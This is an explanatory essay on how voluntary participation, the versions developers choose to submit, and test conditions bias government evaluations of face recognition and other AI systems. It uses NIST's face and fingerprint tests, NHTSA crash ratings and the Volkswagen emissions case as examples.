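# Voluntary Participation and Selection Effects in Government Testing of AI Systems

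## How governments test AI systems and where selection enters

In government testing of AI systems, a public body measures how well or how safely outside developers' software performs. Participation is usually voluntary, so developers decide whether to submit a system and which version to send. The tester often runs it under conditions unlike real use. The systems in the published results can therefore differ from those used at border gates or in police searches. Such a difference is a selection effect when it results from how the tested systems were chosen.

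Face recognition has a long public record of such testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce, has compared face recognition software for more than two decades, and developers from any country may submit theirs.

The most obvious use of government benchmarks is comparing products. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report on software that searches large photograph collections, lists error rates beside developers' names and recommends the most accurate algorithm to users who have no other technical or economic reason to choose. A NIST evaluation is also a basic expectation or an outright requirement for many public and private contracts, according to *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*, an explainer in the trade publication Biometric Update. Neurotechnology, a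 biometrics vendor, said in December 2025 that many tenders had relied on a NIST fingerprint test from 2012.

Lawmakers are another audience. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress mandated that NIST assess biometric technology and certify systems (Garris and Wilson 2005, *NIST Biometric Evaluations and Developments*). Some of NIST's later publications concern the industry as a whole more than any one product. In December 2019, for example, NIST reported how error rates differed between demographic groups in nearly 200 algorithms. More recently, governments have begun to test general-purpose AI models before release to find dangers.

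### One face recognition test from start to finish

NIST renamed its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) in 2023. The renaming did not change the rules for taking part or submitting software, according to the programme's web page, *Face Technology Evaluations*.

A developer trains its algorithm on its own premises, using images it does not disclose. To enter the test, it signs a participation agreement and writes to NIST from an organisational email address. NIST charges no fee, but the developer bears the cost of fitting its software to NIST's programming interface, a published set of functions that every entry must contain. *Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) specifies the main functions. One turns a photograph into a template, a block of data describing the face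 in a format the developer chooses. Another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The developer compiles the functions into a library, which NIST can run without seeing how the code works. The library's file name includes the developer's name and a three-digit sequence number, and NIST publishes the results under that name and number.

NIST then takes each submission through five steps, each of which must be completed before the next begins: validation, timing, full evaluation, report generation and publication. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that validation serves only to confirm that the software gives the same outputs on NIST's computers as on the developer's. The validation images need not resemble the test images, so passing does not indicate accuracy. A developer whose outputs differ may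 fix the software or ask NIST to continue anyway. Timing is stricter, because if the software is too slow, NIST stops, posts no accuracy results and asks for a faster version. In the 2023 interface, the median time to make a template from a small image may not exceed 1.5 seconds, and a comparison may take no more than a tenth of a millisecond.

For the full evaluation, NIST runs the library on photographs it withholds from developers. The main set in the 2019 report held 26.6 million police portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST added 3.2 million webcam images, 200,000 side views and 2.5 million "wild" photographs by journalists and amateurs. The wild photographs came from the internet, so developers might have come across some of them, but none knew which ones NIST had picked. NIST bars the software from learning from the images or contacting an outside server. If it detects an attempt at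 either, it halts all tests for the organisation that submitted the software and deletes that organisation's reports.

NIST publishes the error rates and updates the report whenever another algorithm finishes testing, so readers can compare each algorithm with its current rivals. A developer may submit again after four months. As early as 2019, NIST asked developers to show high accuracy in comparing single pairs of images before entering the track for searching large collections. In October 2026 it set a new minimum accuracy for newcomers to that track, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

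### Matching, thresholds and error rates

Face recognition software does two jobs. In one-to-one matching, or verification, it compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as when a traveller holds a passport up to a gate. In one-to-many matching, or identification, it searches a database (a "gallery") for the person in a new photograph. Grother (2023) summarized these jobs as "Same person or not?" and "Who is that?" in *Face Recognition*, a presentation to the UN's civil aviation agency.

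In both jobs the software produces similarity scores, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a match. That cut-off is the threshold. In one-to-one matching it gives rise to two errors. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. If the same-person pairs have scores u₁ to u_N, the different-person pairs have scores v₁ to v_M, and T is the threshold, then:

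- false non-match rate at T = (number of u scores below T) / N
- false match rate at T = (number of v scores at or above T) / M

Suppose a tester has ten same-person pairs and ten different-person pairs. The same-person pairs score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.81, 0.76, 0.64 and 0.42. One different-person pair, perhaps two sisters, scores 0.72, and the other nine score below 0.60. At a threshold of 0.70, the system accepts the sisters, a false match rate of 10%, and rejects the two lowest same-person pairs, a false non-match rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false match but rejects another same-person pair, so the false non-match rate rises to 30%. The software is the same at both thresholds, so either error rate means little without the other. NIST compares algorithms by fixing one rate and measuring the other. In *FRTE Demographics*, for example, NIST sets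 each algorithm's threshold so that one different-person pair in 100,000 matches, then counts the false non-matches.

One-to-many search has two corresponding error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. False positives are hard to avoid in a large database because it is more likely to contain a lookalike. NIST calculated that, with a database of 26.1 million photographs, limiting false positives to one search in 400 implies a false match in only about one of every 10 billion single comparisons.

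Which error rate matters depends on how the customer uses the software. Detectives with a crime scene photograph may look through a list of candidates themselves, so the threshold can be zero, but an unattended system needs a high threshold. With 12 million people in the gallery, the algorithm Yitu-5 failed to put the right person first in 0.55% of searches. When NIST allowed a false positive in only one search per thousand, Yitu-5 missed the right person in 11.1% of searches of the same gallery, about twenty times the rate.

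### Kinds of test and a short history

All of these are technology tests, which run software on stored data. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin, Wilson and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes them from scenario and operational tests, and testers still use these categories. A scenario test examines a whole system, including the camera, with volunteers in a mock setting such as the entrance to a secure room. An operational test measures one particular system in real use, such as system X at the door of building Y. Stored photographs let a tester give every entrant exactly the same test, even in different years. A scenario test can only be approximately repeated, because each system takes its own pictures and people stand slightly differently each time. But a technology test is less realistic, because it leaves out the camera, the queue and the staff. The 2019 NIST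 report explicitly excludes automated border gates working with live travellers, as well as mistakes by the human reviewers who check the candidates.

The history begins with FERET, a series of US face recognition tests that ran from 1994 to 1997 and already used sequestered images. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) reports that, at one false acceptance per thousand, the one algorithm tested in 1993 rejected 79% of genuine pairs. The rate was 54% in 1997 and averaged 20% in the 2002 FRVT round. The image sets also changed, so these figures show the direction of progress more reliably than its pace. NIST held rounds every two to four years until companies asked for more frequent tests because their products were improving faster than that. In 2017 it began to accept algorithms at any time, at first only for one-to-one matching, according to Route Fifty's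 *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). By March 2023 the one-to-one results covered 702 submissions from 255 providers, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification*. That year NIST moved tasks such as age estimation into a separate Face Analysis Technology Evaluation and dropped "vendor" from the programme's name. Grother noted that "technology evaluation" is the international standard's term for this style of test. Testing stopped for some weeks in 2025, until 8 September, while NIST installed new computers and datasets. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, described new results in September 2026.

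### The chain from the market to the field

Between the software on sale and the errors that people experience lie seven stages: the products on the market, the developers who enter the test, the version each one submits, the attempts it makes, the results that reach the public, the version that customers install, and the performance of that version in use. A gap can open at every link between them. For a miss rate the gaps add up:

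field miss rate = published miss rate + the gaps from entry, version submitted, attempts, publication, version deployed and conditions of use

A reader who sees a published miss rate of 1.0% might want to know how often an average system of this type misses people in practice. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | How a gap can open | Points added | Running total |
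|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | | | 1.0% |
| Developers who enter | Makers of weaker products stay away | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| Version submitted | The developer sends a prototype that is better than its product | 1.2 | 3.7% |
| Attempts made | The best of several versions owes some of its score to luck or tuning | 0.3 | 4.0% |
| Results published | The developer advertises its most flattering result | 0.5 | 4.5% |
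| Version deployed | The customer runs an older release | 2.0 | 6.5% |
| Performance in use | Lighting, cameras and poses are worse than in the test | 6.0 | 12.5% |

NIST's data suggest that the last two gaps can be far larger than in the table. The Japanese company NEC submitted an algorithm in June 2018 that missed 20.0% of searches at one false positive per thousand. Its best entry four months later missed 5.8%, so a customer still running the June software would have had more than three times as many misses. Grother showed a larger change over a longer period, with the false non-match rate of one US developer, Rank One Computing, falling from 28% in 2017 to below 0.2% in 2023 while false matches were held at one in a million. Miss rates also vary with conditions. At one false positive per hundred searches, the algorithm Microsoft-5 missed 1.2% of searches with police portraits, 4.1% with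 webcam images and 34.4% with wild photographs. NIST also tells readers to add an allowance to every miss rate in the report, because real databases contain photographs that no software could match, such as images with no face in them or a face printed on a T-shirt.

A gap can also be negative. Microsoft-5 put the right person first slightly less often than its predecessor from June (it missed 0.52% of searches, against 0.45%), so on that measure a customer who had not upgraded was better off. The sum of the gaps is exact only if each gap is measured with the earlier changes already made, because the effect of one link depends on what came through the links before it. Of eight leading algorithms that NIST compared, NEC-3 had the lowest miss rate on police portraits, 0.4%, and nearly the highest on wild photographs, 38.0%. A buyer who chose it for its portrait results and used it on pictures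 from the internet would have had one of the worst of the eight for that purpose.

Which links matter depends on the question. A police force that installs the same library NIST tested can ignore which developers stayed out of the test and whether the entry was a prototype. It still has to allow for the effects of luck and tuning on the score, and for the effect of its own cameras on accuracy. A legislature that wants to know how well face recognition works in general has to consider every link. The final link differs from the others because poor lighting degrades the same software regardless of how it was chosen. A reader who has only the published score cannot tell whether a gap between that score and performance in use comes from selection or from operating conditions.

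In frontier model testing, public bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examine the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The same chain applies here because the developer generally decides whether to hand over a model and which version to provide, and the public may then use a different version under different conditions.

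## Deciding who is tested: volunteers and absentees

NIST tests only developers who volunteer. Its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) opened the one-to-many track to developers from industry, research institutions and academia but ruled out anonymous entry, so developers could expect to be named even if they scored poorly. NIST tries to make entry easy in other respects, and Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, describes the tests as free, open globally and protective of intellectual property. NIST also accepts only volunteers in its AI Technology Evaluation, a programme for testing other kinds of AI model on withheld data that NIST (2026) described in July.

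### How much of the industry NIST has tested

The one-to-many results of September 2019 covered 203 algorithms from 51 commercial developers and one university. NIST called this a substantial majority of the face recognition industry, though only a tiny minority of academic researchers. The claim is based on the number of developers, not their sales, so the absence of a few companies with many customers could matter more than "substantial majority" suggests.

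Participation also changed from round to round. When NIST took in new algorithms in October 2018, seven developers dropped out and nine joined, so about one in six had left within a year. If developers with weaker algorithms are more likely to leave, the average error rate falls even if no software has improved. Comparing the same developers across rounds avoids this problem.

The programme continued to grow after that. In February 2021 NIST added results for eight algorithms from eight developers to its one-to-many report. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT?* counted 814 one-to-one algorithms from 296 developers and 369 one-to-many algorithms from 105 developers submitted by September 2022. The one-to-one count was lower in March 2026, at more than 350. The 2022 totals include every submission since the tracks opened, whereas NIST does not normally run a developer's older algorithms on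 new photographs, and it had changed its datasets in 2025.

The one-to-many track has fewer developers partly because NIST screens newcomers for accuracy, a requirement it has now made explicit, as Singal reported. The track's average score is therefore likely to be better than it would be if every developer who wanted to enter could.

But not all the volunteers are leaders. Iris ID, which entered the one-to-one track in March 2026, ranked 112th in its best category, with a false non-match rate of 1.08% when false matches were held at one in a million. FPT Telecom of Vietnam debuted in the same update with more modest results, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Both companies could have avoided a middling or poor public score by not entering.

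### Amazon and IBM

Amazon and IBM, two of the largest American technology companies, both sold face recognition to local police in the United States, but as of early 2019 neither had taken part in NIST's test, as Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* pointed out. IBM was reportedly working with NIST on accuracy across demographic groups while it decided whether to enter. Amazon said it could not separate its technology from its cloud platform, Amazon Web Services.

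The test missed some products in American use and included many that American agencies were unlikely to buy. Of the 60 or so entrants whose country the magazine Wired could determine, 19 were Russian or Chinese, and several of these ranked near the top. When the State Department chose the French company IDEMIA to screen passport applications, it cited IDEMIA's superior accuracy among developers from other countries.

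Amazon's explanation is partly persuasive. Customers of Rekognition, its face recognition service, send photographs over the internet to Amazon's computers, which return the results. The version that police bought would therefore have broken NIST's rule against contacting outside servers. The rule is well founded, because a network connection could allow the developer to obtain the withheld photographs or alter the algorithm during the test.

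Still, a developer can separate its matching software from the service around it. Grother and colleagues wrote that they expected organisations to be able to separate their core code from products built for access control or with a graphical interface. Microsoft, which runs a large cloud business as Amazon does, submitted several libraries. In public, NIST was more accommodating towards Amazon. In December 2019, it published its demographic study of algorithms from 99 developers. Craig Watson, the manager of its biometrics research group, said at the time that Amazon's cloud-based software did not work with the testing procedures and that NIST and Amazon were discussing how to test it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*.

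It is unclear whether Amazon ever entered. ID Tech Wire reported a remark by Rank One, a competitor, that Amazon, Clearview AI and Microsoft had not submitted algorithms to FRVT Ongoing, the continuous version of the test, for three years. That can be true only of some tracks, since Microsoft had entered the one-to-many test in 2018. Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine for faces, had entered the one-to-many test by July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers*. IBM left the market, telling Congress in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition the same week.

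In October 2023 Amazon let iBeta, a private laboratory with NIST accreditation, test a different part of its service, Rekognition's liveness check, which is meant to tell a live person from a photograph or mask. iBeta's *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) records that the test ran for two weeks on a Samsung phone connected to Amazon's cloud, and gives the version number of the cloud component. The test shows that a laboratory can examine a cloud product without taking it out of the cloud, although it did not measure matching accuracy.

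### Products that do not suit the test

Some developers object that NIST's results would not describe their products even if they entered. Dean Nicolls of Oosto, which makes video surveillance software, argued that FRVT was designed for forensic searches and did not apply to cameras that identify people in real time. Even NIST's "wild" photographs, he wrote, are relatively clear, well lit and taken at face level. The test did not measure whether software could pick a person out of a crowd, or how well it worked with poor video cameras and extreme angles. FaceTec has a more basic problem, because its software uses three-dimensional face data and NIST supplies flat images. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* notes that the same obstacle rules out Apple's Face ID.

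FaceTec has the clearer reason for its absence, because NIST said in 2019 that it did not expect to test three-dimensional images. Nobody can therefore infer anything about the accuracy of such a product from its absence, but there is also no FRVT result to confirm or contradict FaceTec's claim of one false acceptance in 125 million. Oosto's complaint is a weaker reason to stay out, since NIST has evaluated recognition in video separately and a still-image score would at least describe the matching part of a surveillance system. Still, a buyer of surveillance cameras would be right to give that score little weight.

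### What buyers can infer from silence

Absence would do less harm if buyers could draw the right conclusion from it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that they can. Suppose that five developers have miss rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each knows its own rate, buyers know only that these are the five rates, and the test is free and reliable. If nobody enters, buyers expect a miss rate of 3% from everyone, so the two best developers gain by entering. Buyers then expect 4% from the remaining three, so the developer with 3% enters as well. That leaves two, from whom buyers expect 4.5%, so the developer with 4% also enters. Only the developer with 5% stays out, and buyers can infer its rate.

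The chain of entries stops early when entering is expensive. Suppose entering costs a developer as much as the business it would lose if it looked 1.2 percentage points worse than it is. The developer with a 1% miss rate still enters, and then so does the one with 2%, because buyers would otherwise expect 3.5% from it. The developer with 3% stays out with the two weakest, because lowering the rate buyers expect from it from 4% to 3% is not worth the cost. A buyer who assumes the worst about every absentee would misjudge this developer. The engineering work that NIST's test requires is probably a modest expense for most developers. A company that sells a cloud service may have to rebuild part of that service, but cost alone is unlikely to have stopped one as rich as Amazon.

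A second assumption is that everyone agrees on which product is better, which may not hold in face recognition because the ranking changes with the kind of photograph and the error that matters most. Novetta, a consultancy that works for governments, tested Rekognition in 2017 and found that it identified only about 90% of subjects, even in fairly small databases. It also found that the service was set to avoid false positives and failed to enrol a photograph about a tenth as often as other cloud services, according to ID Tech Wire. The developer of such a service might expect to rank poorly by miss rate, even if its product suits some customers.

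A developer may also be absent because it is new. In September 2026 TrueSight Laboratories, an American developer, rose to the upper ranks of the one-to-many results soon after a strong start in one-to-one matching. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, called it a "mystery" developer. Its earlier absence was not a sign of poor software.

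The argument also depends on buyers noticing when a developer has not taken part in testing, and some do. An executive of NEC's American subsidiary said in 2019 that federal agencies made no purchase without checking with NIST, though NEC's algorithms score well, so the company had an interest in saying so. Competitors such as Rank One also have a reason to point out who is absent. But local police forces bought from Amazon and IBM when neither company had a NIST score.

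Studies of other markets suggest that many buyers do not treat silence as bad news. Film studios usually show films to critics before release but sometimes withhold them. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo examined 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than otherwise comparable films. Audiences tended to be disappointed by the withheld films, as one would expect if they had not guessed why there were no reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo acknowledge that the withheld films may differ in other ways, so the missing reviews may not account for the whole difference in revenue.

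Alan Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressing sales in 20 New York supermarkets before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not, which fits the theory. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once labels were compulsory, which suggests that shoppers had not fully understood what a missing label meant.

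A government department spends more time choosing a supplier than a shopper spends choosing salad dressing, so its mistakes may be smaller. But the people whom police search for do not choose the software, and legislators rarely compare the list of test entrants with the list of suppliers. Both groups are more likely to overlook a missing score than to hold it against the developer.

### How far absentees could change the average

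A tester that knows nothing about the absentees' scores can still calculate how much they might matter. Suppose that a market has ten developers. Seven enter and have an average miss rate of 0.5%, while three stay away. If the tester is willing to assume that each absentee's miss rate lies between 0.5% and 10%, then:

- lowest possible market average = (7 × 0.5% + 3 × 0.5%) / 10 = 0.5%
- highest possible market average = (7 × 0.5% + 3 × 10%) / 10 = 3.35%

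The published average of 0.5% is thus the most favourable value in a range that extends to almost seven times that figure. Measuring the seven entrants more precisely would hardly narrow the range, because its width depends on the absentees' market share and the limits assumed for them.

Counting every developer equally makes sense for describing the state of the industry, but to estimate how often the products in use miss people, it is better to weight developers by sales or, better still, by number of searches. If the entrants' weighted average is still 0.5%, the range changes as follows.

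| Weight given to the three absentees | Lowest market average | Highest market average |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, each developer counting equally | 0.5% | 3.35% |
| 5% of sales | 0.5% | 0.98% |
| 60% of sales | 0.5% | 6.2% |

The lower limit of 0.5% assumes that no absentee is better than the average entrant. Grossman and Milgrom would predict roughly this, but TrueSight's debut contradicts it. With a lower limit of zero, the unweighted range starts at 0.35%. The upper limit of 10% is plausible because Novetta's result for Rekognition in 2017 amounts to a miss rate of about 10%. Novetta used different photographs and settings from NIST's, though, so its figure can help to set a limit but cannot stand in for NIST's missing results.

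A tester can also use this arithmetic to decide which absentees to pursue, since recruiting one large company can narrow the range of possible market averages more than recruiting a dozen small ones. Suppose the three absentees in the last row of the table have 40%, 15% and 5% of sales. If the tester persuades the largest to enter and finds a miss rate of 2%, the possible market average narrows to between 1.1% and 3.0%. The same result from the smallest would leave it between about 0.6% and 5.8%.

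### Bringing absentees into the test

Buyers can require a test result as a condition of purchase, and some already do, according to Biometric Update. A developer that wants the contract must then take the test, whether or not buyers would have noticed its absence. This costs the tester little and needs no new law. But it reaches only companies that want to sell to that buyer, so a federal requirement would not have affected Amazon's sales to a county sheriff. It would also exclude products such as FaceTec's, however good they are, unless the buyer accepted another test in place of NIST's. Some testers publish results under aliases to attract reluctant developers. However, the US Department of Homeland Security plans to name developers in a future round of its identity verification tests, according to Singal (2026) in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

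In 2020, Washington State instead imposed a duty that applies once an agency uses a product. Washington State Legislature's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020) says that a state or local agency that deploys a face recognition service must require the provider to offer a programming interface, or other technical means the provider chooses, for independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. This answers Amazon's objection, because a company can keep its software in the cloud and let testers send photographs to it. If a test finds material unfair differences, the provider must develop and carry out a plan to reduce them within 90 days of receiving the results. Another section, Washington State Legislature's *Testing* (2020), requires agencies to test a service in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant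 effects on people.

The law guarantees access to a product, but its section on independent tests does not appoint a tester, pay for one or require anyone to publish scores. Providers need not disclose proprietary data or open their systems in a way that makes cyberattacks more likely, and a reluctant provider could use these exceptions to offer a slow or narrow interface. The statute exempts driver licensing and some uses at airports and seaports (Washington State Legislature, *Facial Recognition*, 2023). The law firm Akin Gump observed in *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law* that the statute has no enforcement mechanism for agencies that do not comply.

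One clause would be especially difficult for a body like NIST because it requires the tester to disclose its method and data in enough detail for the provider to reproduce the test in full and correct unfair differences. This is fair to a company facing a 90-day deadline, and it helps reveal outside testers' mistakes. But a tester that hands over its photographs can no longer use them for a secret test, and NIST could hardly give a private company police portraits of millions of people. A legislature that copied the law could instead let an independent laboratory repeat the test, so that the provider could challenge the findings without receiving the images.

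The third option is to buy a product and test it without asking the developer. This works for any company that sells to the public, and it tests the same service customers receive. Its main weakness is that the developer can dispute almost any choice the tester made. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition at the default threshold of 80% and reported that it wrongly matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon replied that it had repeated the test with a threshold of 99% and more than 30 times as many faces, and found no false matches. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* objected that Amazon gave no assurance that its customers would avoid the same mistake.

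Both sides had a point, because the ACLU tested a setting that an inattentive police force might use and Amazon tested one that a careful force should use. But raising the threshold also makes a system miss more genuine matches, so a result of zero false matches is incomplete without the rate of missed matches. An outside tester can avoid much of this argument by reporting both error rates at several thresholds, including the default and the one the developer recommends.

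Disputes about versions are harder to settle. When Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher, reported that Amazon's Rekognition classified gender more accurately for some groups than others, Amazon answered that she had not used the version it launched in November 2018. It cited an internal test on 12,000 images that found no significant difference between six ethnic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. An outsider can record the date of each query but may not be able to tell which version of the software processed it, whereas iBeta could name the exact component in its letter. Testing without consent also means sending the photographs to the developer's computers, where the developer could keep them, so a tester that wants to surprise the same company again has to collect new photographs each time.

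## Fixing what is submitted: prototypes and products on sale

A developer that enters a test still has to choose which version of its software to send. Under the 2021 agreement for the one-to-many track, a submission "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". It only has to be a stable implementation that follows the test plan. NIST calls the entries "algorithm prototypes" in that agreement. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) warned in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, the study of demographic differences, that the algorithms they tested were not necessarily available as mature products that a customer could integrate.

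A developer can submit the software it already sells or an experimental version that it will never sell. The results identify each algorithm by the developer's name and a sequence number, so a buyer cannot tell which product, if any, contains it.

NIST has kept this rule in newer programmes. Its *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation* (2025), which covers fingerprint searches, repeats the clause and invites commercial, mature prototype and research software. The AI Technology Evaluation is open to any model that fits its interface and meets its evaluation criteria, according to the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*.

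### What validation proves

NIST's validation step shows only that the library produces the same templates and similarity scores at NIST as it did for the developer, not that the submission is a real product. The developer encrypts and digitally signs the submission, which helps to show who sent it and that nobody altered it in transit.

Neither check involves a customer's copy, so a prototype that nobody can buy passes as easily as a product on sale. Under the 2021 agreement, NIST may not give the submission to a third party without the developer's written consent, or use it for anything except the agreed test and the correction of errors. A police force that asked NIST to compare its installed copy with the tested one would therefore probably need the developer to agree.

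If a customer has the tested library, the test result stays relevant until the customer replaces that library. Grother and colleagues note that customers almost always use face recognition algorithms as shipped, without retraining them on their own photographs. The way the software represents faces therefore stays the same until the next upgrade.

### How much versions differ

Results can depend a lot on which version a company submits. NEC-0, NEC's June 2018 entry, failed to put the right person first in 3.20% of searches, about ten times the 0.31% rate of NEC-2, its October entry. At a strict threshold, the two entries' miss rates differed more than threefold.

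Some of this gap may reflect a choice between speed and accuracy, since NEC-0 prepared templates much faster. Dermalog, a German developer, also submitted one version that searched very quickly and another that was slower but more accurate. A company could advertise the accuracy of its slow version and sell the fast one. NIST's time limits do little to prevent this. In the 2019 report, template creation took from under 20 milliseconds to nearly a second, all within the later limit of 1.5 seconds.

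NEC's improvement was unusual. NIST found that versions from one developer usually differed less than algorithms from different developers, so a developer's name is still some guide to quality. But NIST told prospective users to find out whether their installed software was older than the prototypes in the report, and to ask suppliers for the latest version. It also suggested that police could reopen unsolved cases, because a new algorithm might find people whom an old one had missed.

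The average for all customers depends on how many have upgraded. Suppose that seven in ten NEC customers had kept the June software and the rest had installed the October version, with equal numbers of searches:

average miss rate = 0.7 × 3.20% + 0.3 × 0.31% = 2.33%

That is more than seven times the newer algorithm's rate. Customers with old software may also struggle to find a recent score for it, because NIST's main results pages feature each developer's two latest algorithms. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that these pages could leave out an older algorithm that outperforms its successors.

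### The case for admitting prototypes

Testing prototypes can help buyers, because a government may take a year or more to choose a supplier, and a prototype's score gives it an idea of what will be on sale by then. A test limited to released products would often measure software about to be replaced. It would also exclude universities and young companies that have nothing to sell yet, and established developers might enter less often if they had to finish a product first. NIST wants to measure the state of the art as well as help buyers, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether an algorithm is on the market.

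It is unclear how many entrants a products-only rule would drive away. All but one of the organisations in the September 2019 results were commercial developers, so the rule would have excluded few of them for not being businesses. But it might have excluded many of their algorithms, including some of the most informative.

A prototype's score is useful as a forecast only if the prototype reaches the market. NIST lists reasons why an accurate algorithm might not suit a customer, such as the size of its code, its reliability, its cost and the difficulty of integrating it. The participation agreement does not require developers to report whether a prototype later went on sale. A simple remedy would be to keep admitting prototypes but label them, so that buyers could tell their scores from those of products on sale.

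### Product identifiers in fingerprint testing

NIST's fingerprint test MINEX III comes closer to this. MINEX stands for Minutiae Interoperability Exchange, and minutiae are the points where fingerprint ridges end or fork. It tests whether one company's software can match templates made by another company's software. This matters for the identity cards of US federal employees and contractors, which follow a standard called Personal Identity Verification (PIV). According to NIST's *MINEX III FAQs*, if a developer requests PIV compliance for a submission, that submission needs its own product identifier. Developers register these identifiers with a trade association.

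Even with the identifier, MINEX III is not limited to products. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in Minutiae Interoperability Exchange III* (2019) contains the same clause about production and commercial availability as the face recognition agreement. But the identifier gives buyers a number to look for. NIST's *MINEX III Report Card* (2026) for the American company ROC, formerly Rank One Computing, lists a product identifier, the marketing name "ROC SDK v3.13.0" and a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each of the 21 files tested. The software failed because it placed minutiae in a periodic pattern, so in this case the identifier links a named product version to an unfavourable result.

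Validation is also stricter, because a developer whose outputs fail to match cannot ask NIST to continue anyway. NIST had sometimes been more lenient, until it concluded that mismatches were a sign of software defects. It traced almost all the floating-point inconsistencies to different Windows patch levels or build settings.

If a Windows patch can alter a fingerprint algorithm's output, moving the algorithm to another device might too. Innovatrics, a biometrics company, wrote a letter for users of fingerprint devices made by HID Global. It said the devices used a "platform ported implementation" of its algorithm, meaning one adapted to different hardware or system software, and cited the original's MINEX III results. It added that, under the programme's guidelines, derived products did not need to be recertified. The adapted version may well perform identically, but the identifier cannot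 establish that.

NIST's newer fingerprint search test also publishes product names when developers provide them. NIST's *identy+0001* (2026) lists version 7.2 of both a feature extractor and a search engine from Identy, with a warning that NIST has not verified the information. NIST's *nec+0003* (2026) lists file checksums but no product name or identifier.

### Crash tests with cars from dealers

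The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rates new cars for crash safety, with up to five stars. To test what people buy, it takes the more direct approach of buying cars from dealers instead of accepting specially supplied ones from manufacturers. Each year it selects models, favouring those that are new, redesigned or likely to sell well. Contract laboratories then crash the cars with instrumented dummies inside. In the frontal test, the car hits a rigid barrier at 35 miles an hour.

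Under this arrangement, a manufacturer cannot keep a popular model out of the programme by declining to enter, and it cannot prepare a special car for the test. NIST leaves the equivalent decisions to developers. A manufacturer may request and pay for an optional test, for example after improving a model. The main disadvantage is delay, because NHTSA cannot buy a car from a dealer until it is on sale, and the first customers may have theirs before the rating appears. Another disadvantage is that each crash destroys a car.

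NHTSA carries a rating over to later model years without retesting if no design change affects the result, and it relies on manufacturers to report changes. Buying vehicles from dealers therefore gives the strongest assurance for the model year that NHTSA tested.

Buying an ordinary car for testing also does not stop the manufacturer from designing it around the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side strikes a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating on both sides. The tested cars were the same as those on sale, but most protected passengers less well than the driver's rating suggested.

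### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Car emissions testing in the United States relied much more on manufacturers. They usually tested pre-production cars themselves and reported the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeated only some of the tests. In these laboratory tests, the car runs on rollers at speeds set by a published schedule.

Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised this procedure. In its notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the EPA said the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these suggested a laboratory test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road the software made them less effective, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit.

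The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in ordinary driving. The researchers, who were not looking for fraud, fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on city, highway and mountain roads in California. They also drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle.

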